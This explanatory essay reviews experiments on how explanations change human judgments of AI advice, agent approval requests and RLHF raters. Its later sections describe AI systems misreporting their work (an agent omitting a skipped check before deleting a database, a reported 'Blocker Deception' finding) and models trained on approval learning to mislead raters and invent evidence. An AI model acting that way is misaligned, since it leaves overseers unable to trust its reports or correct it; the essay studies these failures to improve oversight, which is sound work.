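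The main analysis covered 237 people and four axioms, or 948 person-axiom pairs. In 59% of these pairs, the person never broke the axiom. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person later changed their choices to fit the axiom and ended up endorsing it, and intentional if the person kept breaking the axiom and ended up not endorsing it. Of the violations that met either definition, 167 (about 70%) were intentional and 73 were mistakes. Together they made up a quarter of the pairs, and the remaining 16% fitted neither definition. For branch independence, the axiom closest to Savage's principle, there were 58 intentional violations and only six mistakes.

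In Nielsen and Rehbeck's study, by contrast, no participants dropped the same axiom after a conflict. Part of the difference comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revise only if they had selected an axiom and then broken it, so their results left out anyone who disliked the axiom from the start and broke it on purpose. When Herweg and colleagues also left out people who had not endorsed an axiom at the start, the share of clear violations that were intentional fell by about 30 percentage points for every axiom, including a drop from 91% to 63% for branch independence.

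Both ways of counting can be valid because they measure different things. Nielsen and Rehbeck's figures show what people do when they discover that they have broken a rule they wanted to follow. Herweg and colleagues' figures come closer to showing how many of the people who break a rule wanted to follow it in the first place. An economist who wants to know whether violations in general are mistakes needs Herweg and colleagues' figures, while Nielsen and Rehbeck's are more informative for someone who has already endorsed the rule.

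The experiment also doesn't fully support the word "intentional". In roughly 118 of the 167 cases classified as intentional, the person declined the axiom at both the beginning and the end. Some of these people presumably understood the axiom and rejected it. Others may have declined it because they couldn't follow the diagram, violated it without noticing, and left their answers alone when they could revise them. They would be in the same position as Gilboa's B, but the classification would count them as deliberate critics of the theory.

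In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) found that the answer depends on the axiom. They reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory data so that people who had broken many rules did not dominate the results. For each axiom, they compared how often people changed their choices to fit it with how often they changed them to fit its reversed version. They found reliably more self-correction for only two of the six axioms, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The second says that if a person picks A from three options, they should still pick A when one of the other two is removed.

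They tested the second of these again online with 451 Americans. People who had selected the axiom and broken it corrected an average of 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the reversed axiom. Even for the standard axiom, people left most of their violations uncorrected. 51% of participants had selected the reversed axiom, compared with 78% for the standard one, so many were probably not thinking hard about what the rules meant.

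Bayle and colleagues found no reliable difference for the other four axioms, but this doesn't show that people approve of violating them. Few people had selected the reversed versions (only 5% for consistency), so some of the comparisons were weak. Branch independence would have counted as a third success under Nielsen and Rehbeck's original method.

Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. People may reject an axiom such as independence, or they may find it too complicated to recognise that they have broken it. An uncorrected choice is a mistake only under the second explanation, and researchers can't tell which one applies from a record of who revised what. They could instead ask people to apply the axiom to a new pair of gambles before revising. Those who could apply it but still broke it would be more likely to disagree with it.

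### Deference to the experimenter

In all these experiments, participants may change their answers to please the researchers or to avoid looking foolish. The risk is greatest when an expert tells them face to face that their choices are inconsistent. In a 1968 experiment, Kenneth MacCrimmon discussed such inconsistencies with participants in person and then let them choose again, so a desire for approval or embarrassment could easily have influenced them.

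Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to keep expert authority from influencing participants' revisions. Participants first chose their own rules, so the later conflict was between two of their own decisions, and the screen presented no way of resolving it as the default. The researchers also included reversed axioms as a check, because participants who accepted rules just to please them would have accepted those too. But participants might still have deferred selectively, rejecting rules that sounded absurd while accepting ones that sounded like something an economist would approve of.

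Herweg and colleagues thought even this design favoured the axioms. Calling something a "decision rule" and telling people their choices are inconsistent with it suggests that the choices are wrong. They instead called the axioms "choice assistants" and reminded people what they had chosen and what the assistant would have chosen. They also let everyone revisit all their choices, including those consistent with the axioms, so that being invited to revise a choice would not suggest it was a mistake.

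Slovic and Tversky, and later Humphrey and Kruse, instead argued against whatever each participant had chosen. Humphrey and Kruse reasoned that people who merely obeyed would switch equally often whichever argument they read, but 53% switched after Savage's argument and only 36% after Allais's. This gap is weaker evidence against obedience than it seems, because much of it comes from people who started with the pattern of choices that neither Savage nor Allais defends. For the two patterns that do have a defender, switching rates were similar, as would be expected from either obedience or two equally good arguments. Telling participants that they had no obligation to agree may have reduced obedience, but the instructions also attributed the arguments to economists.

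An experiment in Kruse's doctoral thesis provides better evidence. Some people read only the argument against their own choice, while others also read the argument for it. The two groups switched about equally often. If people were simply taking advice, those who read both arguments should have switched less.

Deference is therefore unlikely to explain most of the disagreement between the experiments. The difference in what participants were shown probably matters more. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked about rules in the abstract, and a rule such as independence sounds harmless until someone sees a case where following it means giving up a guaranteed $500,000. Humphrey and Kruse explained the principle using the gambles that participants had just chosen, and gave some participants a reason to break it. Both methods can be fair, because a person may want to follow a rule in general and still want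 to make an exception when they see what it requires.

### What a reversal can reveal about a rater

Raters often make choices that have no correct answer to check. Suppose a rater prefers the more ornate of two AI-written condolence letters, despite having said last week that plain writing is always better. An AI system points out the conflict, and the rater switches to the plain letter.

If the rater stated a standard before reading the explanation and the original choice broke it, the choice was wrong in that limited sense, and the explanation only revealed this. If nobody recorded a standard beforehand, the explanation may have supplied one. Many people will agree that plain writing is better after reading a fluent paragraph saying so, but they might agree just as readily with a fluent paragraph saying that grief calls for more formal language.

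The switch also shows which side of the conflict the rater preferred after thinking about it, at least as the system presented it. A different explanation could have described the same conflict as a reason to relax the standard, and the rater might then have kept the ornate letter as an exception for condolences. The evidence for this preference would be stronger if the rater had also read the best case for the ornate letter and still chose the plain one a week later, with neither explanation in view. It would then be fair to say that this rater, on reflection, would rather keep the standard than the first choice. Another rater with the same standard and the same two letters could reflect just as carefully and keep the ornate one.

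## When an AI system explains its advice or asks for approval

Many questions people bring to AI systems have a correct answer, even if nobody knows it yet, such as whether a mole is cancerous or whether deleting an old database will lose data. Developers often have these systems explain themselves to help people tell which answers to follow. Useful explanations would lead people to follow right answers more often and wrong ones less often, but in several recent experiments, explanations led people to follow both more often.

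### Measuring what an explanation adds

In the standard experiment, a person answers a question, sees an AI system's answer and then answers again. The researchers choose at random which participants also see an explanation.

In the invented example below, two groups each disagree with the system 100 times on questions with two options. In each group, the system is right in 70 of the disagreements and wrong in the other 30. Switching to the system's answer is a corrective change when the system is right and a misleading change when it is wrong.

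| | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the system was right | 35 of 70 (50%) | 49 of 70 (70%) |
| Switched when the system was wrong | 6 of 30 (20%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| All switches | 41 | 67 |
| Net gain in right answers | 29 | 31 |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.5 | 1.2 |

People who read the explanation ended up slightly more accurate, because the system was usually right and they followed it more. But they were much worse at telling its good advice from its bad advice. If the system had been right in only half of the disagreements, and people had switched at the same rates, the net gain would have been 15 right answers without the explanation and 5 with it.

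Without the "answer only" group, a researcher would see a gain of 31 right answers and might credit the explanation, although the answer alone would have produced 29 of them. The researcher would also miss the explanation's main effect, which was to triple the number of misleading changes. Another group that answers twice without any advice can show how many people change their minds just because someone asks them again.

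Some experiments show participants the advice straight away, without first recording their own answer. These experiments can compare the average accuracy of groups, but they can't count how many people an explanation misled.

### Narrative explanations of predictions

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) used this simpler design with 320 people. Half of them predicted whether secondary-school students had passed a course, using facts such as weekly study time and number of absences. The other half predicted whether people earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about two thirds of the time for the students and three quarters for the incomes. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation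 of it. After each of 20 cases, participants learned the correct answer.

Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups, and reliance did not rise steadily with persuasiveness, although the researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance and reduce accuracy. Only the group that read neutral explanations followed the predictions significantly more than the group that saw predictions alone. The extremely persuasive texts contained exaggerated language, which may have put readers off.

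In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues then looked at right and wrong predictions separately. Explanations made people follow wrong predictions more often, and this increase was at least as large as the increase for right predictions. This could explain why relying more on a fairly accurate model did not improve people's accuracy. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and an explanation makes people follow right predictions 5 percentage points more often and wrong ones 12 points more often. People's accuracy rises 3.5 points from following more right predictions and falls 3.6 points from following more wrong ones.

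If both rates had risen by 5 points, accuracy would have risen by 2 points. An experiment with 80 people per group could easily miss that, so the result doesn't rule out a small benefit. But it agrees with a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which Marusich and colleagues cite. The meta-analysis found that older kinds of explanation, such as lists of the features that mattered most to a prediction, also typically didn't improve decisions more than the prediction alone did.

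Participants also took longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations, even though the researchers started timing only when the whole text had appeared. These explanations did not improve the decisions.

### Explanations written for wrong answers

In that experiment, GPT-4o explained its own predictions. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied an attacker who wants people to trust a wrong answer. Each of their 205 participants saw 40 exam-style questions on subjects such as medicine, business and law, each with an answer and an explanation written by the language model Llama 3.3. Thirty of the 40 answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what the rating was based on.

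In about 65% of cases, participants said they had relied on the explanation. Their average trust in these cases was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When they said they had relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Both comparisons depend on people's own reports of what influenced them. The groups also partly reflect how much people knew, since someone who recognises a wrong answer is likely to cite their own knowledge.

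The difficulty of the questions gives a clearer comparison, because it does not depend on such reports.

| Difficulty | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| High | 4.72 | 4.52 |

People could tell good answers from bad ones on the easy questions, where they needed advice least. On the hard questions, they trusted the wrong answers slightly more than the right ones. They tended to trust explanations with citations or statistics and a neutral tone more than flattering or emotional ones. This fits the finding that GPT-4o's neutral explanations increased reliance the most.

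The experiment can't show how much of this trust came from the explanations, because nobody saw the answers without them. Fan and colleagues also used another language model to rate how trustworthy the explanations looked, and discarded the lowest-scoring ones. A real attacker could do the same, but the remaining explanations don't represent what an ordinary system would produce when it makes a mistake. The experiment also measured trust rather than decisions, and someone who rates their trust in an answer at 4.7 out of 7 might still look it up before acting on it.

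### Lay people and doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) describes a larger experiment that included the missing comparison and recorded people's decisions. The 623 participants, who had no medical training, looked at photographs of moles and judged whether each was melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or harmless. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from an AI system that was right about 10 of them.

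Everyone who got help saw the system's prediction and how confident it was. Some saw nothing else. Others also saw a heat map of the parts of the image that most affected the prediction, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Shown with the prediction | When the system was right | When the system was wrong | Overall |
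|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every addition increased both effects, and the written explanation increased them most. The four kinds of help did not differ significantly overall, but the extra harm from written explanations was statistically significant when the system was wrong.

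Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation raised people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the system was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the system was wrong. Adding the explanation therefore raises average accuracy if the system is right more than 58% of the time (6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5)), assuming that people would respond the same way to a less accurate system. This system was right 83% of the time, so anything that made people defer to it more would have raised their average accuracy. People averaged 70% by themselves and 76% with help, and would have scored 83% by copying every prediction.

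An average gain of this kind may not help a patient whose melanoma the system missed, and it doesn't mean that people understood the diagnoses better. When the system was right, lay people trusted written explanations more than heat maps or similar images, and the gap was most noticeable for explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor.

The misleading explanations rarely contained invented details. In one case, the system mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma. Its explanation was that the two halves of the mole had different shapes, a recognised warning sign. A lay person could confirm this from the photograph, but would not know how much asymmetry is normal in a harmless mole, and so could not judge how strongly the difference supported the diagnosis.

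Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming the skin disease in each photograph. Without help, the doctors' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, and AI assistance raised this by about 21 percentage points. When the system was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed. In Columbia DBMI's article *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu says that experts can evaluate an explanation against what they already know, whereas for less experienced people the explanation may become part of the evidence that convinces them.

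This is plausible, but the doctors' steady accuracy is weak evidence for it, because their accuracy could hardly have fallen on the photographs the system got wrong. The system was wrong about two or three of each doctor's 12 photographs. At 11.5% accuracy, the average doctor would have got only about 0.3 of those right without help. A doctor who switched from one wrong diagnosis to another would also have been misled without becoming less accurate.

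A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is more informative. The students relied on the system more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues also found more "deferential" people among the students, meaning those who were never right when the system was wrong. However, this measure partly reflects skill. Someone who ignores the system and is right half the time has a 25% chance of misjudging both photographs the system gets wrong, and so of counting as deferential. For someone who is right 80% of the time, the chance is 4%. The same problem affects the finding that deferential people did worse before they got any help.

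Written explanations improved the doctors' accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone, though this difference could be due to chance. Their one clear benefit was that doctors who read them were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong, which could help a doctor decide when to ask for a second opinion.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

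In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right. If checking an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, people will reasonably skip the check and accept the answer. An explanation should therefore reduce reliance on wrong answers when the problem is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

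In five experiments, 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system. Mazes suit this test because finding a route can take a long time, while checking a proposed one only requires following it and looking for walls. In hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they had an explanation than when they had only the answer. Their reliance on the AI also depended on how difficult the explanation was and how much money they could earn by being right. Showing people AI advice therefore doesn't inevitably lead them to rely on it blindly.

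The theory helps explain why written explanations did so badly with moles. The explanations made the answer easier to accept but hardly any easier to check, because a reader would still have needed a dermatologist's sense of what harmless moles look like. The theory also fits the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, in which people did better when the assistant showed only its evidence.

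Experts may know enough to check explanations that lay people can only accept. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma with AI predictions alone and with predictions plus explanations. Unlike the primary care doctors, these specialists were good at the task, so the explanations could have turned many correct diagnoses into wrong ones. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to cancerous and harmless cases, was 79.9% with the predictions alone and 82.7% with the explanations. But only 34 of them improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

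An explanation can suit its reader better without being easier to check. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, inferred which criteria each of 167 participants used to make decisions, then varied how closely the AI system's explanations matched those criteria. Closer matches made people agree with the system more in two of three tasks. In the third, where the stakes were higher, closer matches improved people's impressions but not their decisions. A manager who cares mostly about cost might approve a plan because the explanation dwells on savings, even if savings were not the reason for the plan or the most important thing about it.

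Telling people how uncertain a prediction is may help more than giving reasons for it. Marusich and colleagues mention an earlier experiment of theirs in which people made better decisions with this information than with the prediction alone. It is useful only if the stated uncertainty is accurate, but it is quick to read and can vary from case to case, unlike explanations that are equally fluent every time.

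### Approving an action and approving its description

An AI agent that asks for permission to act is in effect recommending that action. The person who receives the request differs from a participant in these experiments in two ways. They usually have no first judgment to compare with the request, because they did not know the question would come up. And if they say yes, the agent acts immediately, so a mistake may be impossible to undo.

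The person also knows about the action mainly from the agent's description. Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records to a new database. The agent writes that it has copied every table, that the automatic check reported no errors, and that the old database costs $400 a month. It then asks for permission to delete the old database. The manager reads this and clicks "approve".

Every statement in the request is true. But the check was supposed to compare the new records with a file of expected totals, which was missing. The checking program skipped the comparison, found no errors in the little it did examine, and reported none. But the records of 1,250 customers had never arrived. The manager has approved deleting a spare copy, and the agent instead deletes the only complete one.

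Displaying the exact command would not have helped, because the command to delete the old database is the same whether or not the copy is complete. It would help if the agent described one action and carried out another, or ran into trouble after getting approval and tried something else. An interface can handle these cases by tying each approval to a particular command and asking again if the command changes. This adds requests, and it can't reveal a fact about the situation that the agent left out.

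Current models do make omissions of this kind. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, in two of its tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's summary that the models otherwise performed much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception". OpenAI also reports that instructions added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

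These tests examined the models' reports but not people's responses to them, so they don't show how often an omission leads someone to approve a harmful action. They show, however, that an improved model can become less likely to report its own difficulties. The word "deception" suggests intent, but the manager would make the same mistake if the agent had not considered the missing file worth mentioning.

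How much the manager should learn from the request depends on what the agent would have written if something had gone wrong. Suppose 5 in 100 requests to delete an old database involve a serious problem, and the agent fails to mention it in four of those five. The manager will read a reassuring request in all 95 safe cases and in 4 unsafe ones, so a reassuring request lowers the chance of a serious problem only from 5% to 4%. Suppose the request also had to include the number of records in each database, and the numbers would match in every safe case but in only one of the five unsafe ones. If they match, the chance of a serious problem is about 1%.

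### What an approval rate can show

A company can't tell whether its employees supervise agents properly from their approval rate alone. This rate has the same weakness as the bare rate of switching in experiments on advice. Suppose two employees each receive 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful, and each approves 980, or 98%. One employee might have refused exactly the 20 harmful requests, while the other refused 20 harmless ones, perhaps because they arrived at a busy moment, and approved everything harmful.

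Most requests from a good agent should be approved, so a high approval rate does not prove that employees are careless. To judge the supervision, the company needs to know how often employees approve harmful requests and how often they approve harmless ones. Response times can also help identify some careless approvals, since nobody can read a page of commands in one second, but an employee who spends a minute on the page may still understand none of it.

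Attention is also hard to maintain when harmful requests are rare. An employee who has approved 200 harmless requests in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, and may gain little from reading it carefully. By the reasoning of Vasconcelos and colleagues, such a person will check only when checking takes little effort or when they know a lot is at stake. A request to delete a database should therefore look different from a request to rename a file, and letting an agent do harmless things without asking leaves people more attention for the remaining requests.

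### Recording a judgment before the explanation

Asking people for their own judgment before showing them an explanation is one way to reduce its influence. Xu and colleagues tested this by having some participants judge each photograph before they saw the AI system's prediction, while others saw the prediction first. To make the effort equal, the second group then judged the photograph again with the prediction hidden.

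Final accuracy was practically the same in the two groups, among both lay people and doctors. The share of deferential participants was higher when the prediction came first, by about 8 points among lay people and by 19 among doctors who read written explanations, but the difference among lay people was not statistically significant. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports a suggestion that systems should require a diagnosis from the user before offering other possibilities. That may be good advice, but this experiment gives only modest support for it. Requiring the user's diagnosis first is more clearly useful for counting corrective and misleading changes.

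The drawback is that people have to answer everything twice. If it takes 30 seconds to form an opinion on a request, a person who handles 60 requests a day will spend an extra half hour on them. A first opinion about an agent's action may also be uninformative. For example, a manager who knows nothing about the state of the databases can only guess whether to delete one.

The manager can instead record a condition before the agent starts work, such as "delete the old database only if the new one contains the same number of records". This takes a minute for the whole task and doesn't require an opinion on each request. It also gives the manager a standard that can't have come from the agent's explanation. But someone has to foresee the kind of problem that will arise, and the agent may meet one that no condition covers.

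### Showing evidence that people can check

The maze and fact-checking experiments support this option more than the other three. In the database example, comparing two record counts would have taken a few seconds and exposed the problem, whereas the agent's paragraph took longer to read and didn't reveal it.

It matters who selects the evidence. The similar images in Xu and colleagues' study were real photographs that participants could examine for themselves, yet they increased the harm from wrong predictions by 2.4 points. The system showed only images with the diagnosis it had predicted. When it mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, participants saw melanomas that resembled the mole, but no harmless moles that resembled it just as closely. An agent that chooses its own evidence could similarly show the log of a successful copy and omit the log of the skipped comparison.

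Developers can partly address this problem by deciding in advance what each kind of request must contain. A request to delete data could always include the record counts and the date of the last tested backup, produced by a separate program that the agent cannot alter. Someone has to write and maintain these rules, and people may stop reading the items if a request contains ten of them. It therefore makes sense to require only the two or three that would most often reveal a serious mistake.

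### Giving the best case against the action

The system could also present the strongest reasons for refusing its request. The experiments on considering the opposite suggest that this would make people less one-sided, but none of them involved approval requests. The effect would also depend on what the critic supplying those reasons knows.

If the critic sees only the agent's description, it might warn that the copy could be incomplete. That is true of every copy, so the warning would not help the manager tell safe cases from unsafe ones. A critic that could read the logs might report that the comparison did not take place. Only this second objection should much affect the manager's decision, because it would be rare in safe cases. The agent that wrote the description is poorly placed to raise it, because whatever made it fail to mention the missing file the first time could do so again.

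Cases against an action also lead people to refuse things they should allow. In the earlier example, 20 of the 1,000 requests are harmful. If people would otherwise approve every request, and reading the objections makes them refuse half of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones, they prevent 10 harmful actions and block 49 harmless ones. Reading the objections also takes about five and a half hours, at 20 seconds each. That is worthwhile if the harmful actions would destroy customer records, but not if they would put files in the wrong folder.

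This delay is typical of measures that make people stop and think. Marusich and colleagues describe a study by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which a permanent reminder that the system could be wrong tended to improve people's reliance on a language model. Other measures could reduce reliance on wrong answers, but people took longer to decide. Presenting the case against an action only when the action is costly and hard to reverse would avoid most of that delay.

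### Auditing approvals

An auditor can sample approved requests and check what the actions did. The auditor has to look at the databases, since rereading the agent's explanation would repeat the manager's mistake. An audit comes too late to save the deleted records, but it can show that a certain kind of request often leaves something out.

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare problems. Checking 50 of the 1,000 requests at ten minutes each takes an auditor more than eight hours. The sample will contain one harmful request on average, and more than a third of the time it will contain none. An auditor who concentrates on deletions, payments and other irreversible actions will find more problems for the same effort.

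An auditor who reviews real requests learns how often harmful ones occur, but sees too few of them to learn how well people catch them. To measure that, a company can plant test requests that it already knows are harmful or harmless, and make sure the system never carries them out. It might use 40 requests that each hide a serious problem and 40 harmless ones written in the same style. If employees refuse 30 of the harmful requests and 4 of the harmless ones, a refusal is 7.5 times as likely when there is a problem. If they refuse 4 of each, then however carefully they seem to read, their approval adds no protection.

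The planted problems should include true descriptions with a crucial omission, because employees who catch only false statements would still have allowed the loss of the manager's database. Each test takes attention away from real requests, and 80 tests at 30 seconds each take 40 minutes. Employees who know about the tests may also read more carefully for a while, which improves their supervision but makes the measured rates a poor guide to how they behave when they don't expect a test.

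## Which judgment to record when raters have read an argument

When a rater prefers answer A, reads an AI system's explanation of why B is better, and switches to B, the developer has two conflicting judgments of the same pair of answers. The judgment used for training determines whether the system learns to produce answers like A or like B.

### The case for each verdict

The second verdict may be based on more information. From the explanation, the rater might have learned that a library changed its hours, or seen a contradiction in A that they had missed. A developer who records only first verdicts will train on mistakes that raters already want to take back.

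The advantage of the first verdict is that the explanation can't have influenced it. If the rater switched because the explanation was fluent, the second verdict is evidence about the explanation, not about the answers. If raters see an AI system's opinion first, their verdicts can also make AI systems look better than they are. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label texts on subjective questions, some of them with a language model's suggestions. People adopted many of the suggestions, and language models scored higher against the resulting labels, presumably because the labels had moved towards the answers such models give.

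Recording the rater's verdict both before and after they read the argument takes more of their time but lets the developer see who switched and in which direction. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) used a procedure of this kind in *PrivacyAlign* to collect 3,516 judgments about whether AI agents had leaked private information. Raters compared two messages or other actions, marked any leaks and omissions, chose the better one and explained why. They then saw an AI-written comparison and could revise everything. The comparison listed the information in each response but gave no opinion on whether it belonged there. This suits the task, because a rater may overlook a phone number in a long message but doesn't need a model's view on whether to share it.

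If a question has two possible answers and one is correct, the developer should prefer the verdict that is more likely to be right. When a rater switches, the second verdict is more likely to be right only if the likelihood ratio of the revision exceeds the odds that the first was right. Skilled raters have high odds of being right at first, so their first verdict will often be the safer one to record. The developer can also record the probability that B is better and train on that instead of choosing a verdict.

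### What training on the later verdict rewards

A ratio measured once may not stay the same, because training changes the explanations. If the developer rewards explanations according to raters' second verdicts, the process runs as follows:

1. The system writes explanations for the answers it recommends.
2. Raters read them and give their second verdicts.
3. The developer rewards each explanation whose reader ends up agreeing with it.
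4. Training makes the kinds of text that earned rewards more common.
5. The new version of the system writes the next explanations.

Nobody checks whether the raters who switched had been wrong, so persuading a rater who was right earns the same reward as correcting one who was wrong.

Suppose 200 raters each give a verdict, 140 of them correctly, and then read an explanation that opposes it. The system can write plain explanations, which cite evidence that raters can check, or polished ones, which add confident claims that raters can't check. Plain explanations persuade 60% of the raters who were wrong and 20% of those who were right. Polished explanations persuade 70% of the raters who were wrong and 60% of those who were right. The table shows the results as training makes polished explanations more common.

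| Share of polished explanations | Raters won over | Likelihood ratio | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 3.0 | 74% |
| Half | 95 | 1.6 | 61.5% |
| All | 126 | 1.2 | 49% |

Polished explanations earn almost twice as many rewards as plain ones, so training favours them. Plain explanations leave 24 of the wrong raters and 112 of the right ones unconvinced, so most of the extra agreement comes from raters who were right. A developer who measured the ratio only at the start would keep assuming that a rater who switched had a 56% chance of having been wrong, even after the figure had fallen to 33%.

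Training need not go this way. If raters can check what they read, the easiest way to win their agreement may be to get the answer right. Recording first verdicts doesn't remove the problem completely. A rater who has read no separate explanation may still prefer an answer because it sounds authoritative. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions that link preference data to a related problem, in which models increasingly tell users what they want to hear.

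### More approval without more accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration with human raters. In one task, a model answered a two-option question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and raters had three minutes to decide which option was correct. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem, and raters had ten minutes to test it. The researchers knew the right answers and paid raters more for accurate judgments.

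They compared each model before and after training on a substitute for human approval. For the reading questions, the substitute was a reward model, which predicts people's ratings. One version was trained on judgments of similar arguments and another on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, the substitute was passing the two simplest tests, since raters mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

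| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Raters' errors, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' own accuracy barely improved. In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than chance, although they put in at least as much effort as before. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that were harder to read but still passed the raters' tests. Because the raters gave no verdict before seeing the model's argument, these figures measure approval rather than revision, and the experiment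 can't show how many raters the argument misled.

The training was also less typical than it seemed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code had cut the reading passages so short that, in about 86% to 88% of cases, the model couldn't have worked out the right answer. The reward models had not seen the passages, so the reading model could increase its reward only by sounding right. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the second row of the table with full passages and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They report that Wen and colleagues replied that the reward models' limited information was deliberate and reflected how people evaluate answers.

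The repeat covered one of the three set-ups, involved no human raters, and changed several things at once. Chandna and colleagues then shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, while keeping their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text doesn't explain everything. They accept that training on human feedback gives systems an incentive to mislead, but dispute how strongly this experiment shows it. Together, the two sets of results suggest that training for approval can improve accuracy when the system has the information it needs and the reward depends on it. It is more likely to teach persuasion when raters can't see or check what matters, which is also when developers most want to give them explanations.

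Later experiments have found the same combination of higher approval and lower honesty. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback increased the share of responses with a perfect rating by 48%, to over 80%. It also made several kinds of misleading language more common, including paltering (misleading people with true statements). Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and when training or prompting made models more persuasive, their claims became less accurate.

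Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, isolated the effect of the reward. Their models acted as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, each with a fixed list of evidence so that the researchers could identify invented claims. Apart from a small reward for correct formatting, the models were rewarded only for how much they raised an AI juror's belief in the defendant's guilt. When the juror started out doubtful, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six after 100 rounds of training.

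Choosing sceptical raters may therefore not solve the problem. One model invented evidence in 73% of trials after training with a neutral juror, and in nearly all trials after training with a doubtful one. Logical arguments also tended to accompany larger changes in belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from invented evidence. Not all the inventions were deliberate lies, since the models became worse at recognising their own false claims as training went on. Combining guidance on acceptable tactics with penalties for unacceptable ones gave the best compromise between honesty and persuasiveness. An AI juror may respond differently from a human rater, but these results show how quickly models can learn to exploit this kind of reward.

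### Arguments about how plausible an answer is

Raters often judge matters of degree. In the common-sense experiment by Palta and colleagues, people scored each answer's plausibility from 1 to 5, and there was no single correct score. Some people read an argument for the answer, some read an argument against it, and some read both.

The table shows the average score of correct answers minus that of incorrect ones, calculated from the published averages. One set of questions was about social situations and the other about general knowledge.

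| Arguments that raters read | Social situations | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 1.94 |
| For the correct answer, against the incorrect one | 1.99 | 1.95 |
| Against the correct answer, for the incorrect one | −0.09 | 0.42 |
| For and against each answer | 0.97 | 1.46 |

Arguing for the truth hardly increased the gap, while arguing against it removed most or all of the gap. The gap hardly grew partly because correct answers already scored above 4 and had little room to rise. But arguments for correct answers also lowered their scores, by 0.26 and 0.44 points. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is plausible, readers take this as a hint that it is only plausible.

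Giving raters both sides did not restore their original judgments either. The gap was still about half its original size for social situations and three quarters for general knowledge. A developer who recorded only the later scores would have a weaker signal for telling good answers from bad ones. However, these raters scored one answer at a time, and raters who compare two answers directly might hold on to their first judgment more firmly.

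### When criticism helps

Explanations can also help raters find faults they would have missed. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), raters looked for flaws in model-written answers, either alone or with criticisms from another model. With criticisms, they found flaws in 78% of cases, up from 54%, and their average rating of the answers fell from 5.6 to 4.9. They took about as long either way. A criticism can save effort because the rater knows where to look. For example, a rater who reads that the third paragraph omits a key event can check that paragraph against the source.

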